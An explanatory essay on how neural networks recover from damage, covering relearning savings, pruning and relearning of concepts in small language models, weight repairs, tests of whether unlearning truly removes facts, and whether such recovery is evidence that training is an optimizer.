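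Unusually, their network had two weights on every connection. The slow weight held long-term knowledge, and the fast weight learned quickly but shrank by 1% after every update, so it halved in about 69 updates. Retraining changed mainly the fast weights, which temporarily cancelled the damage to the slow ones. Once the fast weights had faded, the five new pairs returned. The authors compare retraining to correcting a blurred camera. Photographing one familiar scene reveals the blur, and the same correction then sharpens every other picture. Their analysis applies equally to a network with ordinary weights.

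### An example with two weights

Hinton and Plaut explain the effect with a network that has two inputs, two weights and no hidden neurons, and outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Suppose it has learned two items:

- Item A has the input $(2, 1)$ and the correct output 3.
- Item B has the input $(1, 2)$ and the correct output 3.

The pairs of weights that get A right form a straight line, and those that get B right form another. The lines cross at $(1, 1)$, the only pair that gets both right.

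Now suppose that something disturbs the weights and we retrain on A alone until its error is zero. Gradient descent moves the weights at right angles to A's line, which means along the direction $(2, 1)$. The effect on B depends on the disturbance:

| Disturbance | Error on A | Error on B | Weights after retraining on A | New error on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1)$ | 3 | 3 | $(0.8, 1.4)$ | 0.6 |
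| $(1, -1)$ | 1 | −1 | $(1.6, -0.2)$ | −1.8 |
| $(1.6, -0.2)$ | 3 | 1.2 | $(1.4, 0.2)$ | −1.2 |

In the first row, retraining on A removes most of the error on B. In the second row, it increases the error on B, because the two errors have opposite signs and correcting one adds to the other.

The good cases are more common because the inputs of A and B point in similar directions, about 37 degrees apart, so a disturbance usually pushes both outputs the same way. If all directions of disturbance are equally likely, about 80% of disturbances give A and B errors of the same sign. For disturbances of the same length as the one in the first row, retraining on A lowers the average squared error on B from 5 to 1.8.

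The disturbance must be equally likely to go in any direction from the point that solves both items. Its size doesn't matter, since doubling it doubles every number in the error columns. Hinton and Plaut first thought the weights had to be close to the original solution.

The third row shows why the benefit fades as retraining continues. The error on B reaches zero halfway through retraining on A, but further retraining pushes it in the opposite direction until it is as large as it was at the start. An experimenter who tests the omitted items only at the end of retraining could therefore miss an earlier recovery.

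### How much comes back

The average benefit is easy to calculate for a network without hidden neurons. Suppose that noise has changed each weight by an independent random amount $g_i$, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. If the inputs of the two items are the lists $a$ and $b$, the errors are

$$e_A = \sum_i a_i g_i, \qquad e_B = \sum_i b_i g_i$$

A small gradient step of size $\epsilon$ on A changes the weights by $-\epsilon\, e_A\, a$. This lowers half the squared error on B by about $\epsilon\, e_A e_B\,(a\cdot b)$, where $a \cdot b$ is the sum of the products of matching inputs. The average of $e_A e_B$ over the noise is $\sigma^2 (a\cdot b)$, so the average improvement on B is

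$$\epsilon\,\sigma^2\,(a\cdot b)^2$$

A square can't be negative, so on average the step helps B whenever the inputs overlap at all. It improves A by $\epsilon\sigma^2\|a\|^4$ on average. For inputs of equal length, B improves by $\cos^2\theta$ times as much as A, where $\theta$ is the angle between the inputs. In the two-weight example this factor is $0.8^2 = 0.64$, which matches the 64% fall in squared error.

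Hinton and Plaut reach the same formula using steps of fixed length. If every input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the cosine between two random inputs is about 0.5, so one retrained item gives another about 0.25 of the benefit it gives itself. This doesn't depend on the number of inputs. The benefits add up when there are many items:

| Items retrained, out of 100 | Benefit to a retrained item | Benefit to an omitted item | Ratio |
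|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | $1 + 9 \times 0.25 = 3.25$ | $10 \times 0.25 = 2.5$ | 0.77 |
| 50 | $1 + 49 \times 0.25 = 13.25$ | $50 \times 0.25 = 12.5$ | 0.94 |

The bottom row is Hinton and Plaut's own example, which agreed well with their simulations of networks without hidden neurons. The figures apply only to the very start of retraining.

Retraining on one item helps another much less if the inputs can be negative as well as positive. Two long lists of random positive and negative numbers are almost at right angles, and the average of $\cos^2\theta$ is inversely proportional to the number of inputs. With 100 inputs that are each 1 or −1, it is 0.01. However, a larger network can hold more items, which compensates. If such a network has learned 100 items and is retrained on 50 of them, each omitted item still gets about a third of the benefit that a retrained item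 gets.

Whether items left out of retraining return depends on how much they overlap with the retrained items and on whether the network still stores them. If an omitted item stays lost, the network may have erased it, or may still store it in a direction that retraining did not change.

Stone and Jupp, in *Free-Lunch Learning*, prove that this kind of recovery necessarily follows from storing items across shared weights. They connect it to human memory, where relearning some words of a forgotten language seems to bring back others. Hinton and Plaut had predicted a similar effect in people but knew of no well-controlled studies, and they gave two reasons why it might be hard to see. With enough practice, networks tend to use separate neurons for unrelated items, and the relearned answers may compete with the others when a person tries to recall them. Plaut (1992), in *Relearning after Damage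 in Connectionist Networks*, considered the implications for rehabilitating patients.

### Pruning the neurons for place names

Language models have far more structure than these small networks, and researchers can choose which part to damage. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, pruned the neurons that responded most strongly to place names. They wanted to see whether the model would relearn the concept and where it would store it.

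They used DistilBERT and DistilGPT2, which are smaller versions of BERT and GPT-2, and GPT-2 itself. They first fine-tuned each model for three epochs to find the names of people, places and organisations in news text. They then scored each neuron by how differently it responded to place names and to other words:

$$r = |\,\text{mean activation on place names} - \text{mean activation on other words}\,|$$

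Lo and colleagues scored each neuron by the difference between its average activation on place names and its average on other words. A neuron that averages 0.9 on place names and 0.1 on other words scores 0.8, while one that averages 0.50 and 0.45 scores 0.05. They ranked all the neurons by this score, set the weights of the top half to zero and retrained the model.

They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of the names the model marked that were correct) and recall $R$ (the share of the real names that it found):

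$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For comparison, they also pruned half of DistilGPT2's neurons at random. The table gives F1 scores for all types of names, averaged over three runs.

| Stage | DistilBERT, place-name neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, place-name neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, random neurons pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
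| 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| 4 epochs | 0.924 | 0.472 | 0.402 |
| 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost nearly all of its ability to find names, then came within 0.022 of its original score after two epochs of retraining. Six more epochs added only 0.013, leaving it slightly below its original score.

The results for DistilGPT2 were quite different. Pruning the place-name neurons lowered its score by only 0.049, much less than random pruning did, which suggests that those neurons were not the main store of the ability. After retraining, its score was well above the original, so three epochs of fine-tuning had not taught it everything it could learn, and some of the later gains came from ordinary learning rather than recovery.

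The collapse in DistilBERT was probably not specific to place names either. Its F1 score fell by 94.9% on place names and by 96% on all names together, so the model seems to have lost the whole task when half of its neurons were removed. Randomly pruning DistilBERT would help show how much of the damage came from the choice of neurons, but Lo and colleagues report that comparison only for DistilGPT2.

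### Where the concept went

After retraining, Lo and colleagues scored the neurons again to find which responded most to place names. In the original DistilBERT, 22% of the neurons most responsive to place names were in the last layer and 14% were two layers earlier. After pruning and retraining, these shares were 9% and 20%. In GPT-2, the concept spread fairly evenly across the layers.

These shares need careful interpretation because a neuron's score is a rank, which pruning can raise just by removing higher-ranked neurons. Pruning also took more neurons from the later layers, leaving fewer there to relearn anything. Lo and colleagues adjusted for the number of surviving neurons in each layer, which should remove some of this effect.

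The figures for DistilGPT2 are less reliable. The concept-pruning results list 25.8% of the place-name neurons in its last layer before pruning, while the random-pruning results list 7.0% for the same starting model. One of the tables may have its columns swapped, so the apparent difference between concept pruning and random pruning could be an error.

The researchers also compared what each neuron responded to before and after relearning. They took the five words that activated the neuron most at each stage, averaged the vectors representing those words' meanings, and measured the angle between the two averages. Neurons in DistilBERT that relearned place names tended to have responded to related words before.

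One neuron in the second-to-last layer originally responded most to "1970", "Bronze", "Administrative", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". After two epochs of retraining, its top words included "Palestinian", "Venezuelan" and "Damascus". After eight epochs, its top five were "Bronze" and "Egyptian" from the original list, along with "Maltese", "Malaysian" and "Nordic".

This suggests that retraining builds on whatever is nearest to the lost concept instead of rebuilding it from nothing. Lo and colleagues are cautious about the link, because most neurons scored high on both measures and the scores varied widely. DistilBERT recovered nearly all its accuracy, but with different internal features. Lo and colleagues didn't measure barriers, so we don't know whether the retrained network was in the original region of weight space.

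### A model that never had the ability

DistilBERT recovered in two epochs, but it had originally learned the task in only three. To measure savings, we would need to know how quickly an equally damaged model learns to find names for the first time. An experimenter could prune the same neurons from the pre-trained DistilBERT before fine-tuning, then train it on the same sentences. If it also reached about 0.915 in two epochs, the recovery would be ordinary learning.

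Even this control would have learned something about place names from its pre-training on general text. A stricter control would use a network with no pre-training. The first control is appropriate for testing whether a trace of the fine-tuning survived the pruning, and the stricter one for testing whether a trace of any earlier training did.

The same control is essential for unlearning, in which developers train a model to stop giving certain information. A model that no longer answers a question may have lost the fact, or it may still store the fact and have learned not to give it. Relearning can help to tell these apart, using harmless facts, such as the birth years of invented people:

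1. Teach the model the facts, then apply the unlearning method to all of them.
2. Divide the facts into two groups, chosen so that one group gives no clue to the other.
3. Retrain the model on the first group only.
4. Test it on the second group.
5. Do steps 3 and 4 with a model that never saw any of the facts.

Suppose that the original model answered 90% of four-choice questions about the second group correctly, and that the other results are as follows:

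| Model | Score on the second group before retraining | After retraining on the first group |
|---|---|---|
| Taught the facts, then unlearned them | 30% | 70% |
| Never saw the facts | 25% | 35% |

The unlearned model gained 40 points from retraining, but 10 of these could be due to something other than memory, such as practice with the question format. It is fairer to compare the final scores, which were 70% for the unlearned model and 35% for the model that never saw the facts. The original model scored 55 points higher than the model that never saw the facts, so the unlearned model recovered 35 of those 55 points, or about 64%.

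The calculation with two items explains why the control should score near chance. If a linear network starts with all its weights at zero, its error on each item is the correct answer with the sign reversed. If those answers are random and average zero, the product $e_A e_B$ also averages zero, so learning A doesn't help B. Relearning A helps B only if the errors on the two items have a common cause, such as damage to a network that once knew both.

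Some kinds of unlearning may therefore be easy to reverse by accident. If a method lowers the score on every fact through one shared change to the weights, it resembles the disturbance $(1, 1)$ in the two-weight example, where the errors on A and B are equal. Reversing that change for a few facts also reverses most of it for the others.

If the second group of facts returns and the control stays near chance, the facts must have been in the weights, because the retraining data didn't contain them. If the group doesn't return, that is much weaker evidence that the facts were gone, since the groups may overlap too little, or the experimenter may have tested too late in the retraining, after the benefit had faded.

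Producing a large language model that never saw the data takes a lot of compute, because it means repeating the original training without that data. Invented facts avoid this retraining, because no existing model was trained on them. Twin training runs, in which only one model sees an extra passage, are another way to get a comparison. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect any advantage in the GPT-2 model that had seen the passage. Retraining both twins on the passage would test whether that model still relearns it faster.

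### Repairing a damaged language model

Researchers who damage a model themselves know its original weights, so they can measure separately whether the behaviour and the weights return. Bolla, Upadhayula and colleagues (2026), in *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space*, did this with five models of 70 million to 500 million weights. The task was to complete a sentence with one of two opposite adjectives, such as "hot" or "cold".

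They added a pattern of numbers to one weight matrix in each of two layers. The pattern pushed the model's output towards words of hesitation and away from the correct adjectives. They then tried two kinds of repair:

- A direct edit estimates the direction of the damage from the damaged model and subtracts it from the affected weights, without any training. A separate language model chose the settings after inspecting the damaged model and testing a few options.
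- An adapter leaves the damaged matrix $W_d$ alone and learns a small correction. The matrix becomes $W_d + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices, and training changes only these two. The method is called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Here it used 32 examples and 25 training steps.

To compare the weights with the originals $W_0$, they divided the remaining distance by the size of the damage $D$:

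$$E_w = \frac{\|W_{\text{repaired}} - W_0\|}{\|D\|}$$

A value of 0 means the repair restored the original weights exactly, and a value of 1 means the repaired weights are as far from the originals as the damaged weights were. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 64 questions worded differently from the training examples, averaged over three versions of the damage.

| Model | Original | Damaged | Direct edit | Adapter | $E_w$ after edit | $E_w$ after adapter |
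|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 53.1 | 13.0 | 50.0 | 82.3 | 0.27 | 1.01 |
| PubMedBERT | 64.1 | 45.3 | 53.6 | 76.6 | 0.37 | 1.02 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 76.6 | 0.0 | 75.0 | 75.5 | 0.07 | 1.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 14.1 | 0.0 | 14.6 | 0.0 | 0.07 | 1.40 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 45.3 | 0.0 | 44.8 | 78.7 | 0.06 | 1.18 |

The adapter raised the score in four of the five models, but the weights moved further from the original in all five. Since the damage $D$ stays in place, the adapter can reduce the distance $E_w$ only by cancelling it. If the adapter's correction $BA$ is at right angles to the damage, then $E_w^2 = 1 + \|BA\|^2/\|D\|^2$. On that assumption, the correction was about as large as the damage in Pythia and about a sixth as large in SmolLM2.

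In three models the adapter scored far above the original model, by 29 points in BERT and 33 in Qwen. Undoing the damage alone would bring the score back to about the original level, as the direct edit did in most cases, so the adapters had probably learned the adjective task from the 32 examples. Training the same adapter on the undamaged model would measure how much of the gain was new learning.

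The direct edit also changed the models' outputs on unrelated text less than the adapter did. Bolla and colleagues compared each repaired model's next-word probabilities with the original's on 50 factual prompts, using the same measure that distillation minimizes. The average difference was between 0.006 and 0.11 after the direct edit. After the adapter, it was between 1.8 and 3.0 in four models and 12.4 in Pythia. If the original model were almost certain of a word, a difference of 2 would mean that the repaired model gave that word a probability of about 14%.

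The direct edit also leaves the weights slightly wrong, because it removes the original weights' component along the damaged direction together with the damage. Suppose a column of the matrix was originally $(1, 2)$ and the damage added $(3, 0)$, giving $(4, 2)$. Removing everything along the first direction gives $(0, 2)$ instead of $(1, 2)$. The model can still work well if the lost 1 mattered little.

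The damage had blocked these models' ability to complete the sentences, and removing the block restored it without any relearning. So an ability can fall to zero on a test while nearly all of the weights behind it are intact. Pruning is different because the deleted weights are gone.

Damage can also make later learning harder. On a second set of questions, worded like the training examples, Pythia's adapter scored zero after 25 and 50 steps and 20% after 100. When a fixed rule removed the damage before the adapter was trained, the scores at those steps were 56%, 83% and 84%. The original model had scored 70%, so part of this success was again new learning.

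The recovery came mostly from the kinds of edits available, rather than from using a language model to choose among them. On the main type of damage, a fixed rule did about as well as the language model in most of the damaged models. When the damage was spread over attention and other weights, a scripted search and the language model both raised the average score from 25% to 71%, using the same set of possible edits.

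### Removing extreme values without retraining

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) tested a similar repair on a much larger model, Qwen3.5-27B. They overwrote eight rows of one weight matrix with random numbers that had 200 times the spread of the original weights. The original model answered 58.5% of 200 mathematics problems correctly, and the damaged copy answered none correctly.

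The researchers then gave an undamaged copy of the model access to the damaged weights, told it only that some values were corrupted, and let it write and test edits with gradients and optimizers switched off. The copy found a weight 1,397 times the typical size for its matrix. It limited every weight in that matrix and 19 others to at most 15 times the typical size.

The repaired copy solved 33.0% of the problems. Applying the limit to the damaged matrix alone gave 55.0%, close to the original model's score, so changing the other 19 matrices had lowered the score. The repair also raised accuracy on six sets of questions about images that were not used to choose it, from 7.3% to 70.2%, or 83% of the original model's accuracy.

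The repair recovered none of the lost information, since the values it left in the eight rows were uncorrelated with the original ones. Because the noise was so strong, nearly all of the repaired values must have ended exactly at the limit, with random signs. The copy worked because it didn't need the correct values in those rows, as long as the wrong ones were not enormous. Zhang and colleagues found the same tolerance in the robust layers of image classifiers. The copy never relearned anything, so there are no savings in relearning to measure.

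The three smaller models in the same family, with 2, 4 and 9 billion weights, failed to repair their own damaged copies. The smallest made no edit, and the other two submitted edits that left the copies at zero.

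## Whether recovery is evidence of optimization

Training often regains a low loss after damage, and Flint's definition treats this as a sign of optimization. A sceptic could accept the experimental results but argue that recovery was inevitable, because gradient descent lowers the loss, training was still running, and many different networks fit the data. On this view, recovery is evidence only that the training program worked correctly.

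### The redundancy objection

The most precise sceptical argument comes from a reviewer who called part of Flint's definition redundant. A basin of attraction already contains every state from which the system reaches the target set. If a perturbation leaves the system inside the basin, it still reaches the target, and if the perturbation pushes it outside, the definition does not require it to recover. So the words "despite perturbations" add no requirement beyond having a basin.

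In the equation that Qiao and colleagues use for a perturbed run, if the only error is $\delta$ at step 5,000, the next weights are $f(y_{5000}+\delta)$. Every later step applies $f$ as usual, so the rest of the run is identical to one started from the weights $y_{5000}+\delta$.

This holds only if the errors stop. In an extreme counterexample from Qiao and colleagues, an error returns the weights to the same point $x$ before every step, so the run never gets beyond $f(x)$, however wide the basin is. Less extreme errors can also matter if they keep coming. In Wu and colleagues' example with two minima, SGD left a minimum where full-batch descent could have stayed. So "despite perturbations" does add a condition when the errors come from SGD noise or a defective chip.

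The objection is right about the definition for a single push, but the experiment is still worth doing because it tests parts of the basin that ordinary runs never visit. Most of what researchers know about the basin comes from runs that start at random weights, which are a small and unusual sample of all possible weights. A half-trained network with a corrupted layer is very different from that sample. Some starting points outside the sample are bad ones. Dohare and colleagues found that networks trained on many tasks in a row could hardly learn new ones.

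### What a run remembers besides its weights

The sceptic's argument also assumes that the next step depends only on the current weights, but with momentum it depends on earlier gradients too. Suppose two runs minimize the loss $\tfrac14(y^2-1)^2$, which has minima at 1 and −1, with a step size of 0.1 and momentum of 0.9, and both reach $y = 0.05$. If the momentum sum is 0, the run settles at 1. If earlier steps have left a momentum sum of 1, the next step takes $y$ to −0.035, and the run settles at −1.

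The sceptic can still describe a perturbed run as a run from another starting point by counting the momentum sum and the step number as part of the state. But that run starts with momentum from earlier training and perhaps 5,000 steps left before the step size reaches zero. People rarely start training from such a state, so ordinary runs are little help in predicting whether it leads to a low loss.

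The limited training time also matters. *The ground of optimization* suggests that a definition could include a deadline, so that a system counts as optimizing if it tends towards its target set up to some time $T$. A late perturbation can then push a run out of the basin because too few steps remain, even if the run could have recovered with more steps.

### Does every step lower the loss?

Gradient descent lowers the loss only under a condition on the step size. If the curvature along a step never exceeds $s$, then

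$$L(\theta-\eta g)\;\le\; L(\theta)-\eta\left(1-\tfrac{\eta s}{2}\right)\|g\|^2$$

With a step size $\eta$ of 0.1 and a curvature of 10, a gradient step lowers the loss by at least $0.05\,\|g\|^2$, where $g$ is the gradient. The guaranteed decrease is zero at a curvature of $2/\eta$, and above that the loss may rise. In Cohen and colleagues' full-batch runs, the curvature settled near this limit. In SGD, the guarantee covers only the loss on the current batch.

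A training run can stop at a high loss even if every step lowers the loss. The forum post *Defining capability and alignment in gradient descent* (2020) illustrates this with two optimizers that differ only in their starting weights. One ends at the global minimum and the other at a local minimum with a higher loss. Neither has malfunctioned, because both stop where the slope is zero.

The post defines an optimizer's capability as the amount by which it improves its objective over a long run, and calls it robust if a perturbation hardly changes it. Suppose a clean run lowers the loss from 2.3 to 0.1, a capability of 2.2. A perturbed run that ends at 0.12 has a capability of 2.18 and counts as robust, while one that ends at 1.5 has a capability of 0.8 and doesn't. By this definition, recovery is a separate property that gradient descent may or may not have. The post also argues that gradient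 descent minimizes the slope rather than the loss. Its author later withdrew the formula for this, but the example above doesn't depend on it.

No theorem fills the gap for large networks. Qiao and colleagues' bound does not cover errors that move training into a different loss basin, and changing a single weight of an untrained ResNet-20 can do this.

### How hard the target is to hit

The argument that many networks fit the data is stronger, at least for easy tasks. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, describe an earlier experiment with Guess & Check, a method that draws random weights repeatedly until a network has a low enough training loss. On the very simple tasks tested, these networks did about as well on new data as networks trained by gradient descent. If random guessing can find the target set, a perturbed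 run doesn't need much steering to return to it.

For a language model, guessing is hopeless. Scherlis and Belrose estimated the probability of drawing a network with nearly the same predictions as the trained Pythia 31M, a small language model, from the distribution of its random starting weights. The answer was about

$$\frac{1}{10^{\,360{,}000{,}000}}$$

This estimate covers only the region around one trained network. Reordering the neurons within a layer gives copies elsewhere that compute the same function, but including them would make little difference. A layer of 1,000 neurons has about $10^{2568}$ possible orders, so even 100 such layers would reduce the exponent by less than 260,000. The estimate also leaves out networks with an equally low loss but different predictions, which could matter much more, and the method tends to underestimate the size of the region. The estimate is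 therefore good evidence that returning to the same function by luck is impossible, but weaker evidence about returning to the same loss.

Even if every run reaches zero training error, chance could still decide which function it finds. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) defines the probability that an optimizer starting from random weights ends at a particular function that makes no errors on the training data, and treats this probability as the size of the function's basin of attraction. Suppose three functions have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the perturbation replaces all the weights with new random ones. The training error returns to zero every time, but the perturbed run finds the same function as the clean run with probability only $0.6^2+0.3^2+0.1^2 = 0.46$.

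Scherlis and Belrose favour the hypothesis that the probability of training reaching a given kind of solution depends mostly on its volume, meaning how much of weight space it occupies. In their view, the optimizer lowers the loss and the architecture makes simple functions abundant. They doubt that the strongest version, in which training samples solutions exactly in proportion to volume and fit, holds for real networks. If a weaker version is true, someone sceptical that recovery is evidence of optimization can explain well why perturbed runs end at solutions that work equally well on new data, but not how those runs reach a low loss.

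Flint's definition excludes trivial cases because the target set must be small compared with the basin. In his example, water stays in a capped bottle, but its target set is the same as its basin, so it has not moved towards a smaller set of states. Light pruning is close to this trivial case, since almost any large subnetwork of ResNet-20 could match the full network.

### What happens to other programs

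The usual reply to the sceptic is Flint's contrast with ordinary software, most of which isn't robust when someone overwrites a variable mid-run.

Danglot, Preux and colleagues (2016), in *Correctness Attraction*, found that ordinary programs often still produce correct output after a value is changed while they run. They ran ten Java programs, including a sorting routine, a sudoku solver and an encryption program, a total of 2,917,701 times. In each run they changed one value once, either by adding 1 to an integer or by flipping a true-or-false value. The output was still correct in 67.76% of the runs.

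One of Danglot and colleagues' example programs counts down from a starting number. On each pass through the loop, it drops the last two binary digits of the counter and merges the remaining digits into a running result. In each run, they added 1 to a single reading of the counter, covering every pass for every starting number up to 100. Only 5 of the 4,950 runs gave a wrong answer. In one of these, the program started at 3, and the change turned 3 into 4, introducing a digit that no other pass produced. In nearly all the other runs, the program either discarded the change with the last two digits or got the same digits from another pass.

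The program doesn't steer towards an answer, yet it passes a perturbation test 99.9% of the time. Surviving one small change is therefore weak evidence of optimization in a neural network too. Optimization does differ from ordinary software when the changes are larger. Danglot and colleagues only added 1 to an integer, whereas the square-root program can still reach the answer from almost any moderate number. An experiment that compares training with other software should make large changes to both.

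### Improbable results and robust processes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, proposed a different test, which looks at the result instead of the process. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) ranks all the possible outcomes by preference and asks how unlikely a random choice would be to do at least as well:

$$\text{optimization power}=\log_2\frac{\text{number of possible outcomes}}{\text{number of outcomes at least as good}}$$

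Optimization can be measured in bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of reaching the second best of eight outcomes, which is $\log_2(8/2) = 2$ bits. If some outcomes are more likely than others by default, the measure uses their probabilities instead of counts. With random starting weights as the default, the estimate for Pythia 31M is about 1.2 billion bits.

Yudkowsky's measure and Flint's robustness can disagree. Suppose that the state is a whole number from 0 to 1,023, that numbers closer to 700 are better, and that three programs start at 0:

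- The counter adds 1 exactly 700 times and stops.
- The range-finder adds 1 if the number is below 600, subtracts 1 if it is above 800, and otherwise stops.
- The target-finder moves by 1 towards 700 and stops there.

Someone now adds 300 to the number when it reaches 100.

| Program | Result without the push | Bits | Result with the push | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter | 700 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.8 |
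| Range-finder | 600 | 2.3 | 600 | 2.3 |
| Target-finder | 700 | 10 | 700 | 10 |

Without the push, the counter scores as high as the target-finder and far above the range-finder, because the measure depends only on where the program ends. Flint's test ranks the range-finder above the counter, which doesn't correct for the push at all. Only the target-finder does well on both tests.

Improbability of the result and recovery from damage can also disagree as measures of optimization in real networks. A program that copies a trained network from a disk produces an extremely improbable result but won't repair the copy if someone corrupts it. A small network that regains its accuracy on an easy task can be robust even if its result scores few bits of improbability.

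Both measures share a weakness, which a commenter on Flint's essay illustrated with a program that repeatedly sets a variable to zero. The program recovers from every change to the variable and always ends at a single value, so it gets the highest possible score for both width of basin and smallness of target. Yudkowsky addresses a similar case, arguing that we don't need to suppose a coin that always lands heads wants to do so, because "it always lands heads" is a simpler description. He writes that talk of optimization is useful when we can perturb a system so that we can no longer predict its steps in detail, but can still predict a narrow final outcome.

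Training meets this condition for the loss, since the final accuracy of a perturbed ResNet-20 is predictable to a fraction of a percentage point even though nobody can predict its path through weight space. Training mostly fails the condition for the function the network learns, because even a tiny early change makes the network's answers on individual images hard to predict.

The number of bits of optimization also depends on the choice of default distribution, which commenters on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* dispute. Some object that someone who knew exactly how a system worked would never be surprised by its result, and so would never call it an optimizer. Others reply that the measure only describes how surprising the result would be if no optimizer were present. The commenters also disagree about whether gradient descent is an agent. One defines optimization as moving a state up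 an ordering, which would make gradient descent an optimizer but not an agent, since it never has to choose between gambles. Recovery supports the claim that gradient descent is an optimizer but has no bearing on whether it is an agent.

### Controls for a severe test

A comment under *Measuring Optimization Power* explains why an unlikely result isn't enough to show that an optimizer produced it. If any real optimizer would score at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits is evidence against an optimizer, even though it has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of occurring without one. Similarly, if gradient descent restores a network's accuracy in 95% of trials and a process that doesn't steer restores it in 90%, a recovery is only weak evidence for gradient descent over the other process. Experimenters should choose tests that the process that doesn't steer would usually fail.

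The most direct control is to remove the gradient. After the perturbation, the experimenter continues training one copy of the network normally, leaves a second untrained, and moves a third in random directions with steps of normal length. If the untrained copy still has a low loss, the perturbation did no damage. If the randomly moved copy regains a low loss, the target set is easy to reach. If only the normally trained copy recovers, the recovery depends on the gradient.

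#### Cost compared with a fresh start

Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objects that his measure doesn't account for the number of trials. Flint's definition doesn't either, so a run that recovers in ten steps and one that recovers in a million both count as optimization. To judge how quick a recovery is, the experimenter trains a new network from random weights, with the same step-size schedule as the damaged one, and compares how long the two take.

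Suppose a new network trained from random weights reaches a loss of 0.15 after 20,000 steps. If the damaged network needs 1,000 steps to reach the same loss, most of its earlier progress survived and training used it. If it needs 20,000, the damage erased that progress, and the recovery is ordinary training from a different starting point. This is still evidence of a wide basin, but not that the run returned to its state before the damage. If it needs 30,000 or never reaches that loss, the damaged network is a worse starting point than random weights, which is evidence against a wide basin.

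#### A model that never had the ability

As in the tests of relearning, the control is a network that never had the ability but has received the same damage. If the original network relearns the ability much faster than the control learns it, a trace of the ability survived.

If a trace of the earlier training survived the damage, that supports the claim that the network returned to an earlier state. But it also means that the damage was shallower than it looked, so recovery was a weaker test of the training process. If both networks learn equally fast, the result is not evidence of a return, but it is evidence that training reaches the ability from very different starting points, which is closer to what Flint's definition requires.

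#### The same answers, not only the same loss

Danglot and colleagues distinguish between partial and perfect checks of a program's output. Checking that a sorted list has the right length is partial, because a wrong list can pass. Their perfect check for sorting compares the list with a correctly sorted one. For a perturbed training run, the final loss is a partial check, and the closest equivalent of a perfect check is comparing every answer with the unperturbed run's.

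A partial check can be very loose. For 10,000 images in ten classes, the number of ways to be right on exactly 92% of them is

$$\binom{10{,}000}{800}\,9^{800}\approx 2^{6550}$$

Reaching 92% accuracy is still a remarkable feat, since there are about $2^{33{,}219}$ possible sets of answers altogether.

If the perturbed run gives the same answers as the clean run about as often as clean runs with the same data order match each other, training has returned to a narrow target. If the loss recovers but the answers don't, the target is the set of all networks with about that accuracy. Summers and Dinneen found the second result on CIFAR-10 after one-bit changes. This is evidence against a return to the same function, but not against a return to the same loss.

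#### Changing the labels, the optimizer and the code

Gradient descent corrects the weights directly, so training is most likely to recover when the weights are what was changed. Flint's basin of attraction includes the whole computer, so a sceptic can fairly ask what happens when an experimenter changes something other than the weights.

Swapping two class labels for the rest of the run changes the target of training. *The ground of optimization* calls a system retargetable if a tiny change gives it a new target set and leaves it equally robust. In one of its examples, changing a sign in a robot's code makes the robot take a ball to the highest point of a valley instead of the lowest. If a network learns the swapped labels about as well as the original ones, training follows whatever loss the experimenter supplies, and the old function wasn't simply the one the architecture favoured. If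 it can't, its earlier recoveries may have depended on features that suited the old task. In Flint's terms, learning the swapped labels shows retargetability, not robustness, because the system no longer moves towards its original target.

Perturbing the optimizer's stored numbers is a harder test, because the gradient doesn't point back to their old values. If the loss recovers after a large finite error in Adam's averages, the basin extends along these dimensions too. If it doesn't, the claim of robustness should cover only the weights. Recovery is already known to fail when the average of squared gradients is infinite.

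To perturb the code, the experimenter could copy the procedure of Danglot and colleagues and change one value at a time, at every place in the training loop and at many different steps. Adding 1 to the index of a training example would probably be harmless. Adding 1 to a step size of 0.1 makes that step 11 times as long, which could move the weights far away or have no lasting effect. The share of runs that still reach a low loss would roughly measure how much of the program the basin covers. A high share would make training more like Flint's tree, and a low share more like his robot, which may stop working after a small change to its circuits.
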